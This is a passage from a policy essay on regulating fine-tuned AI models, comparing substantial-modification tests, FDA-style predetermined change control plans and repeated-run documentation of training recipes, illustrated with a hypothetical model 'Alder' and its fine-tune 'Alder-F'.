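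Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg propose extending the idea to general-purpose models in *The Regulation of Fine-Tuning* (2025). They would decide whether a modification is substantial by combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", in which the modifier considers whether the change introduces a new risk or increases an existing one. A company that made a substantial modification would become both a provider under the AI Act and a manufacturer under EU product liability law, so it would have both the safety duties and the liability for damage.

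Unlike a compute threshold, consequence scanning would distinguish between two $28,000 fine-tunes of Alder, one for legal advice and one to remove refusals. But the test can cover the second only if consequences alone can make a modification substantial. It also depends on the modifier's honesty, and someone who removes safeguards to commit a crime won't file an accurate assessment. Product liability could still give legitimate businesses a reason to check the consequences of their changes, because they have assets that an injured person can claim.

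In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung are more cautious about regulating modifiers directly. They point out that modifiers are numerous and varied, so detailed duties would be hard to enforce and could discourage useful work. They expect governments will need to require original developers to reduce the risks of later modification, for example by restricting which changes customers can make. They would add direct duties for modifiers who could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises their position as putting voluntary guidance and duties on original developers first.

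This works well for a hosted model, whose developer can refuse a customer's training data. If Alder's weights are open, its developer can't supervise Alder-F and can act only before release. It can test how much harm a determined modifier could do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and keep the weights private if the harm would be too great.

Hosting companies could take over part of that job. Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model, while controls on the platform that runs it can remain. A cloud company could stop serving a fine-tune that failed a safety test, but it couldn't stop someone from running a copy on their own computer.

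### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulators have a similar problem with devices that contain AI, because a manufacturer may want to retrain its software every few months. A 2022 change in US law allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If a later version follows the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new submission.

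Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new hospitals and sell any version that finds at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed set of test images. Choi and colleagues note that the FDA's non-binding guidance recommends that the company record any version that fails its criteria and not use it. Under a comparable EU rule for high-risk systems, retraining isn't a substantial modification if the provider foresaw or planned it in the original assessment.

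Under this approach, the regulator would approve a plan covering a range of future models, and every version within that range would keep the same approval. Approval of version 5.2 would depend on whether it met the plan's criteria, not on whether it still counted as version 5. The criteria would have to cover safeguards as well as benchmark scores, because otherwise a developer could weaken a model's refusals without breaking the plan.

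The main difficulty is that a tumour detector has one stated purpose and a measurable error rate, whereas Alder has millions of uses and nobody can list every ability that further training might add. A regulator could partly address this by approving updates only while the model stayed below agreed limits on a few dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, but this would miss dangers nobody had thought to test for.

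A plan also covers only the company that submitted it. If a hospital's contractor retrained the tumour detector without the manufacturer, the contractor couldn't rely on the manufacturer's approval. Nor would the plan of Alder's developer cover Alder-F. Alder-F's maker would need a separate approval if the law required one. Otherwise, the plan would have no effect on Alder-F.

### Describing the recipe

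A rule that names a checkpoint doesn't cover the different checkpoint produced by running the same training again. Choi and colleagues proposed in October 2026 that developers should instead document the "recipe", which consists of the base model, the training data, the procedure and its settings, the software, and a statement of which random choices vary between runs. Each checkpoint is one sample of what the recipe can produce.

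Their proposal concerns documentation, not the legal definition of a covered model. The developer first sets a minimum score and the share of runs allowed to fall below it, then runs the recipe repeatedly and counts the failures. If a recipe failed one time in ten, the chance of 22 successes in a row would be 0.9^22, or just under 10%. So showing with 90% confidence that the failure rate is no more than 10% takes at least 22 runs, even if none of them fail. In a survey of 300 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, Choi and colleagues found none whose documentation gave a failure rate, and only three that reported results from more than one run.

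Changing the data creates a new recipe, which can produce very different results. A small language model, BERT-base, passed all 59 runs when the researchers trained it to spot made-up answers to questions. When they used the same procedure on dialogue data, it failed 20 of 29 runs. Because Alder-F's maker used its own data, nothing Alder's developer had established about its recipe would apply to Alder-F. The maker would have to do its own runs, which the proposal doesn't require.

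For Alder-F, 22 runs would cost about $616,000, instead of $28,000 for one. For Alder itself they would cost about $6.1 billion, so the method suits small models and routine fine-tuning much better than frontier training. Choi and colleagues argue that the publisher of a recipe pays once for evidence that everyone who reruns the recipe can use. They acknowledge that the publisher has an interest in the result and that outsiders can't confirm that it counted every run, although an auditor with access to the data could repeat some runs.

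A legislator could go further and write a rule that names a training recipe. The rule would cover every model the recipe produced, including ones not yet trained, and a company couldn't evade it by rerunning the recipe with a different random seed. But adding or removing one training example makes a different recipe, so the rule would be almost as easy to evade as one that relied on a hash.
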